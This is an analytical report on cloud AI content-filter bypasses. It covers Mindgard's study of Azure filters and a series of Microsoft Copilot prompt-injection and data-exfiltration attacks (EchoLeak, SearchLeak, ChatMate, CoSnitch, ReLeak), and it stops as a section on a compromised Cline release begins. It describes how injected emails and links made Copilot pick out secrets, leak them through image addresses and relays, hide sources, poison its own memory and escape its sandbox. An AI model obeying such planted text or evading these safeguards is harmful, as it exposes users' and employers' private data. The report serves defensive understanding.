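# What happens when cloud AI content filters are bypassed: data exposure, unauthorised access, manipulated decisions and misinformation

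## What hosted AI content filters do, and what a bypass is said to cause

A hosted model is an AI model that runs on a provider's servers and that other companies' applications use over the internet. For example, a bank can rent a language model from a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google and build a customer chatbot around it. As a safeguard, providers also offer a content filter, a separate classifier that screens the text or images going into and coming out of the model.

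Classifiers make mistakes, and people can provoke those mistakes deliberately. A bypass occurs when an input or output that the filter should have stopped gets through. Security researchers have warned that bypasses can expose confidential data, give intruders access to internal systems, distort decisions and spread misinformation. How directly a bypass leads to any of these harms depends on what the filter was protecting and what other defences the attacker faced.

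### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer types a question into the bank's chatbot. The application adds the bank's standing instructions for the model, perhaps with some account records or help pages, and sends it all to the provider as a prompt. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the next steps on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Classification models check the prompt. If they detect content over the limit, the request fails and the application gets an error code instead of an answer. Otherwise, the model generates an answer, the classifiers check that too, and the application receives either the text or a marker showing that the filter cut some or all of it. The developer's code then determines what the customer sees.

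Microsoft documents gaps in this arrangement. If an application asks for the answer as a stream, the service sends it in pieces until it finds one that breaks the rules, by which point the earlier pieces have already gone out. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The application can detect this only if its developer has written it to check the response for an error message.

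Google's equivalent, Model Armor, works in much the same way, inspecting both the prompt and the answer. But according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, Model Armor only returns a verdict, and the service that called it has to enforce it. Customers can also run it in a mode that logs violations without blocking anything. Google recommends starting in this mode so that a company can see how often the filter would block harmless requests before it blocks any.

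An agent is an application in which the model can call tools, for instance to search a mailbox or update a record, and then read what they return. Microsoft's Azure documentation therefore lists four checkpoints for filtering: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output. The two tool checkpoints work only for agents and are still in preview, which means they are available for trial. An agent's filter settings replace those of its model, so if a company gives an agent separate settings without tool checks, nothing scans the tool calls or responses, even if the model's settings are strict.

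### What the filters look for

Some filters detect harmful content, such as hate speech, and others detect attacks on the model, meaning attempts to make it break its rules or follow someone else's instructions. Providers tend to sell the two together, often with checks for personal data, as in *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS.

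| | Microsoft Azure | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | Hate, sexual content, violence, self-harm | Hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct | Hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, child sexual abuse material |
| What the customer adjusts | How severe content must be before the filter blocks it | The strength of the filter in each category | How certain the classifier must be |
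| Attacks on the model | Prompt Shields, with separate checks for user prompts and for documents | A prompt attack filter | Prompt injection and jailbreak detection |
| Personal data | Detection in preview, off by default | Blocking or masking | Inspection, with redaction in the advanced version |

Azure's harm filter grades each text as safe, low, medium or high in each of its four categories. By default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, it blocks medium and high in both prompts and answers. Any customer can change this threshold, but switching the filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Google's settings look similar, but "high" refers to how certain the classifier is, not how harmful the content is. On any of these products, a stricter setting catches more violations but also blocks more innocent requests. For that reason, Google advises customers to start at its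 high or medium settings, which will let some attacks through.

Microsoft's Prompt Shields has two checks, each of which returns true or false. One covers what the user types, and the other covers documents, emails and web pages in which a third party may have hidden instructions. Only the check on the user's prompt is on by default, and it is the only one of the two in Microsoft's list of default safety policies for text models. Under the default settings, an attacker can therefore hide instructions in a document without having to bypass Prompt Shields. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* tells developers to mark which part of the prompt came from the user. With two of Amazon's methods for calling a model, Amazon's filter does not check for attacks if those marks are missing.

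In all of these products, the filter only assesses a piece of text. Access controls in the file store, login system or application determine who may open a file and whether to reset a password. A filter for personal data cannot replace these controls, because it treats an address the same way whether the customer who lives there or a thief has asked for it. None of Azure's default harm categories covers statements that are merely false.

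Microsoft (2025) distinguishes between probabilistic and deterministic defences. A classifier such as Prompt Shields is probabilistic because it makes attacks less likely to work, but some still succeed. A permission is deterministic. If the assistant's account cannot open the payroll folder, no wording will get the assistant to read it out.

### Mindgard's warning

Mindgard, a London security firm that sells automated attack testing for AI systems, tested two Azure filters, Prompt Shields and the one for harmful text. It reported in *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* (October 2024) that an attacker could get past both. It warned that a bypass could expose confidential information, allow unauthorised access to internal systems, and lead to manipulated outputs or the spread of misinformation. The flaw could also compromise applications that rely on AI for decisions, according to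 the firm.

Mindgard placed the filters in front of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and compared how they classified texts before and after alteration. For the harmful-text filter, it used 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, 109 of them labelled as hate speech in the dataset. An alteration counted as successful if it lowered the filter's severity score below a set threshold. For Prompt Shields, Mindgard used a collection of jailbreak prompts and counted an alteration as successful if it changed the classification from attack to harmless. Both filters detected far fewer of the altered texts.

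Mindgard reports that the harmful-text filter was 90% accurate on the unaltered posts. If that is ordinary accuracy over the whole set, it is a poor score, because a filter that flagged nothing would have been right about all 891 harmless posts and scored 89.1%. That makes the 90% an unreliable measure of how well the filter worked to begin with, although Mindgard still got texts past the filters that they had caught before.

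The larger limitation is that Mindgard scored only the filters' verdicts. In its test the model had no private files to read, no tools to use and no decision to inform, and the results do not include the model's answers to texts that got through. The four consequences are therefore predictions about other people's systems. Mindgard is more careful in its discussion of consequences than in its summary. In the discussion, it limits the claim to "specific cases" and writes mostly about offensive or dangerous answers from the model. Its one concrete example is an application that uses a filter to keep abusive language out of social media posts. The prediction needs hardly any further assumptions in that example, because the filter is the only safeguard against a hateful post going online.

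Mindgard reported the harmful-text problem to Microsoft on 4 March 2024 and the Prompt Shields problem on 6 June. On 18 June Microsoft rated the issue as moderate and said it was working on fixes. Mindgard wrote that Microsoft had put stronger mitigations in place by October. Prompt Shields was still in public preview at the time of the June report. Microsoft announced the preview on 28 March 2024 (Zarfati, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks*) and made the product generally available on 3 September (Shao, 2024, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields GA*).

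Mindgard's article reports no measurements taken after the mitigations, so its figures describe the filters of early and mid-2024 and don't show how well the current ones perform. However, Microsoft wrote in 2025 that some attacks may still evade its defences, and that it tries to design its products so that attacks that get through don't harm customers.

### From a bypass to damage

The four consequences belong mostly to LLM-integrated systems, which are applications in which a large language model (LLM) reads data, uses tools or informs decisions. In such a system a bypass turns into damage through a chain of harm with five steps:

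1. The input passes. The filter misses text that it should have stopped.
2. The model obeys. It follows the instruction in that text, where it might have ignored or refused it.
3. The model has data or powers. Something that the attacker wants is within its reach.
4. The application acts. It displays the answer, sends the message, runs the command or records the decision.
5. Someone is harmed.

Mindgard's test covers the first step. The others depend on the model, its permissions and the code around it.

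Microsoft describes an attack that involves nearly all of them. An employee asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains hidden text instructing the model to search the employee's documents and pass on what it finds. If the model follows these instructions and the application has some way to send data out, the attacker receives the documents.

The same bypass would get the attacker nothing confidential if the company had used access controls, which Microsoft offers its customers, to keep the assistant away from its confidential files. The data would also be safe if the assistant could read everything but the application had no way of sending data to a stranger. Microsoft took this second approach after Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, reported a flaw that let data leak out. It closed the route the data had taken and some similar ones, so the fix did not depend on recognising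 the next malicious page. Requiring the user's consent can also break the chain at the fourth step. Copilot in Outlook, Microsoft's email assistant, can draft a message, but the user has to approve and send it.

An attacker can manipulate a decision even when the model has no access to secret files or tools. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. The model affects the outcome only because the recruiter believes its score. The attack harms the better candidates, who never hear back, and the employer, who may never find out.

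### Attacks by the user and attacks from outside

The candidate with the doctored CV never uses the recruiter's system, so the attack differs from a jailbreak, which is a user's own attempt to make a model break its rules. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker enters the text as the user, and indirect when the attacker hides it in an email, web page or file that the model reads on someone else's behalf. Shao explains that an indirect attack can happen whenever an application processes information that neither its developer nor its user wrote. An assistant that reads incoming email does this almost constantly.

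Vendors use different terms for these attacks. AWS uses "prompt injection" for users' attempts to override the developer's instructions, while Microsoft uses "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks". A buyer who reads that a filter detects prompt injection should ask whether it checks users' prompts, documents or both.

Who can be harmed also depends on who typed the text. In a jailbreak, the answer goes back to the user who bypassed the filter. That user sees another customer's secrets only if the application gave the model data the user wasn't entitled to see, which is a permissions error even if the filter is perfect. Otherwise, the harm comes from what the user does with the output, and the victims are people outside the conversation. In an indirect attack, the victim is often the user. For example, the attacker can't access the user's mailbox, but the assistant can, and it is following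 the attacker's instructions.

A program in this position has long been known in computer security as a confused deputy. It has more privileges than the person asking, who tricks it into using them. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" deputies by comparing the problem with SQL injection, an attack in which text that someone types into a web page runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by using a database feature that keeps commands and data apart, so that a visitor's text never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and the stranger's email as one run of text, all with the same standing, and predicts what comes next. Training and markers can teach a model to favour some parts of the text over others, but the underlying technology still doesn't separate them.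 Aim Security, the firm that found the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, similarly told Fortune (2025) that the problem came from a fundamental design flaw in AI agents.

If this is right, filter failures should be expected, and the damage depends on what the model can reach. David C suggests that designers assume a successful injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The rule of thumb that follows, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. For example, no company would let a random correspondent operate its internal tools, so a model reading that person's mail should not operate them either.

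Under this view, filters have a smaller role. David C accepts that various techniques make prompt injection harder but warns against products that claim to stop it. Microsoft's guidance for developers agrees that traditional input checks are not enough on their own and recommends several layers of defence. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection the way developers fixed SQL injection. Microsoft expects somewhat more from engineering. Its research system FIDES aims to rule out indirect injection in agents by controlling how information flows through them. The disagreement is limited, because FIDES works on the system around the model, and Microsoft says that reliably detecting the malicious text itself is still an open research problem.

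### How providers rate these flaws

Providers decide which reports to fix first and which to pay for mostly by the consequences of the attack. Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems rates a prompt injection as critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any interaction from the victim (a "zero-click" attack). If the attack requires interaction from the victim, the rating drops to important. The classification also lists flaws that only let an attacker influence the model's output, but gives them no rating.

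Microsoft lists the same three outcomes for inputs altered to make a model misjudge them, which is roughly the method Mindgard used against the filters. Mindgard's report received a rating of "moderate", which is not among the three, though Microsoft ranks it below important. Microsoft handles reports of harmful content through a separate process, which classes them as in or out of scope for investigation and gives them no severity rating. Red Hat, a business software company, defines critical and important in nearly the same way, and states that it does not class harmful content as a security vulnerability.

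Google makes the same distinction in its bounty programme, launched in October 2025, which pays outside researchers to report AI flaws. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini apps, earn up to $20,000, and theft of sensitive data earns up to $15,000. Multipliers can raise the top award to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

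Google's AI bounty program pays nothing for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek lists prompt injection as excluded too, but this can only mean injection with no further effect, because Google's examples of qualifying flaws include two indirect injections. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* describes one that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

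Google had explained the exclusion of jailbreaks a year earlier, in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, so its impact is hard to assess. It is also hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which matters when only the first reporter gets paid. And any given model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so paying for each new wording could mean endless payouts. A Microsoft contest on the related problem of prompt injection gives an idea of the scale, with just over 800 participants producing more than 370,000 prompts. Google's *How we're securing the AI frontier* adds a practical reason, which is that the feedback button inside a product records the model version and the context of the conversation, both of which safety staff need to work out what went wrong.

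These are good reasons not to run a bounty on jailbreaks, but weaker reasons to think that jailbreaks do little harm, which Google does not claim. In the same 2024 review, Google concedes that jailbreaks have "real, negative effects", reports that researchers kept asking for a wider scope, and promises some of them grants to study the excluded problems.

The best evidence against the division comes from *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), which examined the policies of 264 companies. Vendors accepted reports of traditional security flaws, such as unauthorised access to data, in 90% of cases, compared with 71% for prompt injection, 45% for harmful outputs and 27% for jailbreaks. The paper also found that most incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that journalists, users and researchers submit, concerned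 content safety, which vendors were less likely to accept reports about.

The comparison has weaknesses. Only 48 of the 264 companies mention AI flaws in their policies, so the percentages for jailbreaks and similar flaws are based on a small group. A database built from public submissions is also more likely to include an offensive chatbot than a data theft, which the victim may never notice and the company may never announce. And a content incident doesn't have to involve a filter bypass, since a model can produce something harmful without being attacked. Still, even if the record is heavily skewed, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that content problems are minor.

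On Microsoft's scale, two of the harms Mindgard warns about, exposed data and unauthorised access, get the top two ratings. A manipulated decision, such as a rigged CV score, counts as influence on the model's output, which has no rating unless the application then does something privileged with it. Misinformation counts as content, which has no severity scale. The lack of a high rating for manipulated decisions and misinformation is therefore no evidence that a bypass would be harmless.

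## Data exposure: Microsoft 365 Copilot from EchoLeak to ReLeak

Data exposure is the best documented of the four harms in Mindgard's warning, and much of the evidence comes from one family of products. Microsoft sells organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and its other office software, and offers consumers a separate personal Copilot. Between June 2025 and December 2026, security researchers published six named attacks that got private data out through these assistants: EchoLeak, Reprompt, SearchLeak, ChatMate, CoSnitch and ReLeak. The researchers carried out all six on test accounts, and nobody has identified a victim.

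### What Copilot can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot can read almost anything that the employee using it can read. When the employee asks a question, Copilot searches the organisation's data for relevant material and adds what it finds to the model's prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about things that were never in its training data, such as last week's sales meeting. The search covers the employee's mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office files, internal SharePoint sites and Teams chats, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

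Only employees can use their organisation's Copilot, but anyone can email an employee. A stranger's message arrives in the same mailbox as the finance director's, and a search can return both. The model then receives the stranger's text and the company's private files in a single prompt, with the lack of separation that David C describes.

Simon Willison, co-creator of the Django web framework, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for this combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. His commentary on Ravia's article, also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), argued that every system with all three will have the same security problem.

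Microsoft could not remove the first two elements, because a workplace assistant would be of little use without access to company files and incoming email. Microsoft instead tried to recognise malicious text before the model saw it and to block the routes by which data could leave, but EchoLeak got past both kinds of defence.

### EchoLeak, control by control

Aim Labs, the research arm of the security firm Aim Security, developed EchoLeak in January 2025. In this attack, an outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material. As instructed, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its prompt and writes it into a web address that leads to the attacker's server. When the employee's browser requests that address, the server records the request, including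 the stolen information.

This is a zero-click attack, but it works only if the employee asks Copilot a question for which it retrieves the attacker's email. Aim Labs made this more likely by writing a long email that covered many everyday workplace topics.

Four controls should have prevented the theft. The first was a classifier for indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA). Detecting Aim Labs' email would have stopped the attack, but the classifier missed it. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence, and Ravia argues that such emails are inherently hard to detect because their instructions could just as well be meant for the human recipient.

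The second control removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers, so that attackers could not lure employees into clicking an address that contained company secrets. It missed links written in a less common format. An attacker could steal data through this gap alone if an employee clicked such a link.

The third problem was that Copilot, which was supposed to remove outside images as well as links, missed some images for the same reason it missed some links. A browser normally loads a page's images automatically, so an image address can carry data out without a click. If Copilot had removed the images, the attacker would have needed the employee to click a link.

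The last control was a content security policy, a list that tells the browser which domains it may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but several of Microsoft's own services were. Aim Labs found that one of them, belonging to Teams, would fetch an outside address on request. The browser sent the data to Teams, which passed it on to the attacker. An earlier version used SharePoint in a similar way, but the victim had to accept an invitation first. If the list had contained no service that relayed requests, the image would not have loaded. A clickable link would still have worked, because this part of the policy only covered images.

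EchoLeak therefore had two versions. The one-click version worked only if the classifier and the link removal both failed, while the zero-click version worked only if the classifier, the image removal and the domain list all failed. The classifier was the only control that would have stopped both versions by itself. The theft required the filter bypass, but working controls on Copilot's output would still have prevented it.

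Access permissions worked as intended, in that Copilot opened only what the employee was entitled to open, but it then passed that material to the attacker. Tighter permissions would have reduced the amount of data at risk without preventing the attack. Ravia writes that the attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, which includes the chat history, the material Copilot had fetched and details such as the names of the user and organisation. That is less than everything the employee could read, but the attacker had Copilot select the most sensitive part of it. The attacker also had Copilot leave the malicious email out of the sources it cited, so the employee had no obvious reason to look for the email.

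The vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists EchoLeak under the public identifier *CVE-2025-32711*, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (INCIBE, 2025). Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the timeline from public sources in *EchoLeak*. Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, and the flaw was disclosed publicly on 11 June. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers.

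Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind. "Real-world" here means that it worked on a product in commercial use, but they write that Microsoft fixed it before anyone was harmed.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch: attacks that begin with a link

*Reprompt* (2026), a report by the data security firm Varonis, describes the next attack, which targeted personal Copilot and started when the victim clicked a link to Copilot's genuine website. The link contained a prompt written by the attacker, and Copilot ran it as if the victim had typed it. A filter that only scans documents and emails would have had nothing to check.

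Copilot's safeguard against sending personal information to outside websites applied only to the first web request, so later requests could carry the data. The attacker's server could also reply with new instructions based on the data it had just received, and the attack continued even if the victim closed the chat. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reports that the researchers extracted the target's name, location and details from past chats, and that security software on the victim's device failed to detect the attack. Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Microsoft 365 Copilot was not affected.

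Five months later, Varonis disclosed that a similar link worked against the business version of Copilot. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how Copilot treated text in a link to its enterprise search page as an instruction to search the victim's email and put the result into an image address. Varonis was surprised that this worked because it had understood the business version to have extra guardrails.

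Microsoft had anticipated dangerous output here too and had added a step that turned it into harmless plain text, but that step ran only after Copilot had finished its answer. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image by the time the clean-up began. The list of trusted domains failed much as it had in EchoLeak. This time the relay was Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which fetched the attacker's address from its own servers.

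Taler argues that the attack needed all three flaws, two of which are types of web bug that security teams have known about for years. The injected instruction made those two useful to an attacker. In the demonstration, SearchLeak stole only the subject line of one email, but it contained a security code that a thief may be able to use to get into another account.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, rates SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) as "critical" but gives it a score of only 6.5 out of 10. The score reflects that the victim has to click and that the attacker can read data but not change it. Microsoft's own classification for AI flaws would suggest the lower rating of "important", because the attack needs a click.

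The third Varonis attack, CoSnitch, again targeted personal Copilot. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the researchers asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt automatically. Copilot said this was impossible, but its explanation disclosed an undocumented setting that allowed it. A prompt delivered this way could search any accounts the victim had connected, including Gmail and Google Drive, and send out the results through Copilot's normal ability to fetch web pages. In one test, Copilot retrieved an email containing a password.

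CoSnitch also let an attacker tamper with Copilot's long-term memory. If the victim asked Copilot to summarise a malicious web page, hidden text on the page could add instructions to that memory. United Nations University notes that the instructions survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. Varonis used the method to make Copilot describe a known software vulnerability as harmless, so the same flaw could mislead the victim as well as expose data.

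Varonis describes CoSnitch as a threat to enterprises, but United Nations University says it did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot. Company data was at risk mainly where employees had given their personal Copilot access to it, for instance by connecting an account they used for work.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August 2026. Microsoft's advisory lists the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, as critical, with a score of 8.8. None of the three Varonis reports describes an injection classifier that the researchers had to defeat. The attacks worked mainly because Copilot treated the contents of a link as the user's request and then had a way to send data out.

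### ChatMate: a way out through the code sandbox

Copilot can also write and run code, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet or draw a chart. It does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to contain any damage and, in Copilot's case, has no internet access. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, by Lahav (2026) of the data security company Rubrik, describes an attack that broke out of the sandbox.

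A safety layer normally makes Copilot refuse code that appears to probe its surroundings. Lahav got past it by disguising the code as a legitimate task, although Copilot occasionally examined the code and declined to run it. Lahav gained full administrative control inside the sandbox and later escaped to the machine running it. The attacker could then type prompts into the victim's Copilot, read the complete answers and decide what to ask next. In the other attacks, the attacker was mostly limited to what fitted into a web address.

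The victim only had to give Copilot a malicious document. Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, a Japanese press report on a Rubrik briefing in Tokyo, says that the victim saw only a harmless answer about that document. The report also says that the attack got around the sandbox's isolation because the machine running the sandbox had an internet connection, though the sandbox itself did not. Rubrik reported the flaw to Microsoft in February 2026, and Microsoft fixed it in April and paid a $48,000 bounty.

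The escape exploited CVE-2026-32193, which INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32193* (2026) describes as a path traversal flaw in Azure Kubernetes Service, which Microsoft uses to run and manage software. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is supposed to stay in. The flaw had nothing to do with recognising malicious language. Lahav had to bypass the safety layer to run the code, but a sandbox exists to contain hostile code. If this one had held, the attacker would have controlled only a sealed environment with no connection to the internet.

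### ReLeak: the same team, eighteen months later

Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak became part of Cato AI Labs. On 3 December 2026 the team published ReLeak, a set of three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The researchers used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts, Infosecurity Magazine reports. As with EchoLeak, the attacks began with an email from an outsider and got past Microsoft's XPIA protections. Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed one that looked like part of the user's task, according to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*.

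The three attacks differed in how the data left:

- In the first, Copilot put the data into an image address, and Bing passed it on to the attacker's server. Microsoft patched this flaw (CVE-2026-124115) on 15 November.
- In the second, Copilot created a file with the data hidden in a link, and one of Microsoft's background services opened the link while processing the file. This worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft patched the flaw (CVE-2026-124132) on 11 November.
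- In the third, Copilot ran code that sent the data directly from the sandbox to the attacker. Microsoft patched the flaw (CVE-2026-78501) on 17 September.

Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* adds that the file attack could send out data after the chat had ended, and that the third attack contradicted Microsoft's documentation, which says the sandbox blocks outgoing network traffic. The researchers believed an attacker could combine the three methods but did not demonstrate this.

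| Attack | Product | What the victim did | Filter or safeguard that failed | What else went wrong | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | Injection classifier | Link and image removal, trusted domains | January 2025 | May 2025 |
| Reprompt | Personal Copilot | Clicked a link | Data-leak check, after the first request | Link ran a prompt | August 2025 | January 2026 |
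| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link | Output clean-up, which ran too late | Link ran a prompt, trusted domains | Date not published | By 4 June 2026 |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Uploaded a document | Safety layer for code | Sandbox escape | February 2026 | April 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Personal Copilot | Clicked a link or summarised a web page | None described | Link ran a prompt, open web access, writable memory | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 |
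| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a question | Injection classifier | Bing relay, file processing or sandbox network limits | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September to 15 November 2026 |

Only EchoLeak and ReLeak are documented bypasses of the injection classifier, the kind of filter Mindgard tested in Prompt Shields. They are also the two attacks in which an outsider needed nothing from the victim except normal use of Copilot. An attacker who could persuade someone to click a link often had an easier way to gain access.

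### A design problem or a working repair process?

Cato's researchers concluded from ReLeak that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. In their view, the underlying problem is still that an assistant can obey text written by an attacker. Willison made a similar argument in 2025 and was not surprised that the classifiers were easy to defeat.

ReLeak is good evidence for this view. Microsoft had known since January 2025 that a carefully written email could get past its classifier, and a similar approach still worked in the summer of 2026. The routes for extracting data also recurred. SearchLeak relayed data through Bing, and the first ReLeak attack did the same months after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak. ChatMate and the third ReLeak attack both got data out of a code sandbox that was supposed to have no internet access. Each new feature can add another route. At the Tokyo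 briefing, Lahav said that the three elements of Willison's trifecta are what make an assistant useful, and that all three are expanding.

Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes another chain of flaws, separate from the six attacks, in both the business and consumer versions of Copilot. Microsoft has since patched these flaws under CVE-2026-24299. Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* covers yet another way to expose data.

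However, a long list of flaws is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because researchers put so much effort into a widely used product for which Microsoft pays bounties. Microsoft also publishes advisories for cloud flaws it has already fixed, for transparency, and a company that repaired its service quietly would have a shorter list. The researchers also have a commercial interest. Aim's report on EchoLeak recommends the firm's own guardrails, and Varonis ends its reports by offering a product demonstration. There is little reason to doubt the technical findings, since Microsoft accepted them and patched the flaws, but the predictions about future attacks deserve more caution.

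Several of the flaws were also ordinary mistakes that Microsoft can fix without a model that can tell instructions from data. It can stop a link from running a prompt, clean up output before the browser displays it and repair a path traversal bug.

The repair process did work in one important respect, because Microsoft had a fix in place for all six attacks by the time the researchers published the details. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so customers did not have to install anything. When customers run software themselves, attackers can use a published flaw against anyone who is slow to update, but the published Copilot attacks would no longer have worked on any customer.

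However, Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, five to fix Reprompt and eight to fix CoSnitch. It fixed the ReLeak flaws faster, taking between four weeks and three and a half months for each. Users were exposed during those periods and before the researchers found the flaws.

Both readings can be true because they concern different parts of the attack. Microsoft has patched individual routes for leaking data before the public learned of them. The patches have not made Copilot reliably ignore outsiders' instructions, and ReLeak suggests that better classifiers have not done so either. A company deciding whether to use such an assistant should therefore expect more flaws of this kind, even if it trusts Microsoft to fix each one.

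Reddy and Gujral consider which defences would have stopped an attack like EchoLeak. They expect strict limits on where the browser can send requests, and human approval for using outside content, to block the zero-click theft. They give several other measures a failing mark at that final step, including labels that separate trusted from untrusted text in the prompt. They ran no experiments, so these are judgements, and they are not entirely consistent. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak would fail by design if Copilot never used emails from unknown outside senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet their table gives a similar rule a failing mark.

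Still, the emphasis on exits fits EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, in which the data left through a Microsoft service that the browser was allowed to contact. If the service had refused to fetch arbitrary outside addresses, the automatic theft would have failed in all three cases, however cleverly the attacker had worded the instructions. But an assistant that cannot fetch web pages or show outside images is less useful, and ReLeak's other two attacks show how hard it is to find every exit in advance.

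### How far to trust "no known exploitation"

The sources differ in how firmly they rule out victims. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Varonis says only that it has seen no evidence of real attacks using CoSnitch, and Cato says it is not aware of any customers affected by ReLeak. Microsoft's advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch list exploitation as "No". STAR Labs' *Microsoft Azure Kubernetes Service* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's data on the ChatMate flaw, also lists that flaw as not exploited.

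Security firms can only report what they observe, and these attacks leave victims little to notice. According to Reddy and Gujral, someone hit by EchoLeak would have seen what looked like a broken image or link. In SearchLeak, the answer might have looked odd for a moment. Varonis writes that CoSnitch's web requests looked the same as Copilot's other page requests, and that the change to Copilot's memory left no log entry that security tools would flag.

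The victim's employer might not have seen much more. In EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, and a Microsoft server then contacted the attacker. From inside the company's network, this would have looked like normal use of Microsoft's products. Microsoft runs Copilot and the services that relayed the data, so it is in the best position to search for past attacks. But it also has an interest in finding none, and the advisories do not explain how it checked.

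Microsoft published its SearchLeak advisory on 4 June, before Varonis described the attack in public, and the record shows no later revision. The CoSnitch advisory came out on the same day as the fix. Both "No" entries therefore date from before customers had a public description they could use to search their own records. Both advisories also list exploit code as "unproven", even though Varonis had working attacks, so their fields are a poor guide to what an attacker could already do.

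There are some reasons to think that large-scale theft did not happen. Only someone who had found a flaw independently could have used it, and only before Microsoft fixed it. Criminals who steal company data also often demand money for it, which brings the theft to light. But a spy who wanted to read one executive's email would have no reason to reveal anything. Independent discovery is also plausible. Microsoft's CoSnitch advisory credits three finders separately, one of them a Microsoft employee, which suggests that more than one party had found the flaw before it was fixed.

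Public records can also overstate harm. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, says that the attack directly caused harm through data theft. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, from Thailand's cybersecurity agency (ThaiCERT), describes the same flaw as a research demonstration with no reports of active exploitation. Anyone who counts harms from incident databases needs to check for entries that report a demonstration as actual harm.

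Some traces do survive. ThaiCERT advises administrators to look for Copilot search links with unusual contents and for abnormal connections to Bing's image service. An EchoLeak email would normally stay in the victim's mailbox unless someone deleted it, so a company could search for one long after the attack. Varonis says the only record of CoSnitch's planted instructions is in Copilot's memory settings, where users rarely look.

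## Unauthorised access: the compromised Cline release of February 2026

The Copilot attacks have no known victims, but the Cline case involved a real attacker and users. Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. On 17 February 2026, an unknown party published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool, which users downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it. The attacker used a stolen publishing credential, and the theft probably began with a bug report containing instructions for an AI model.

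### From a bug report to the publishing credentials

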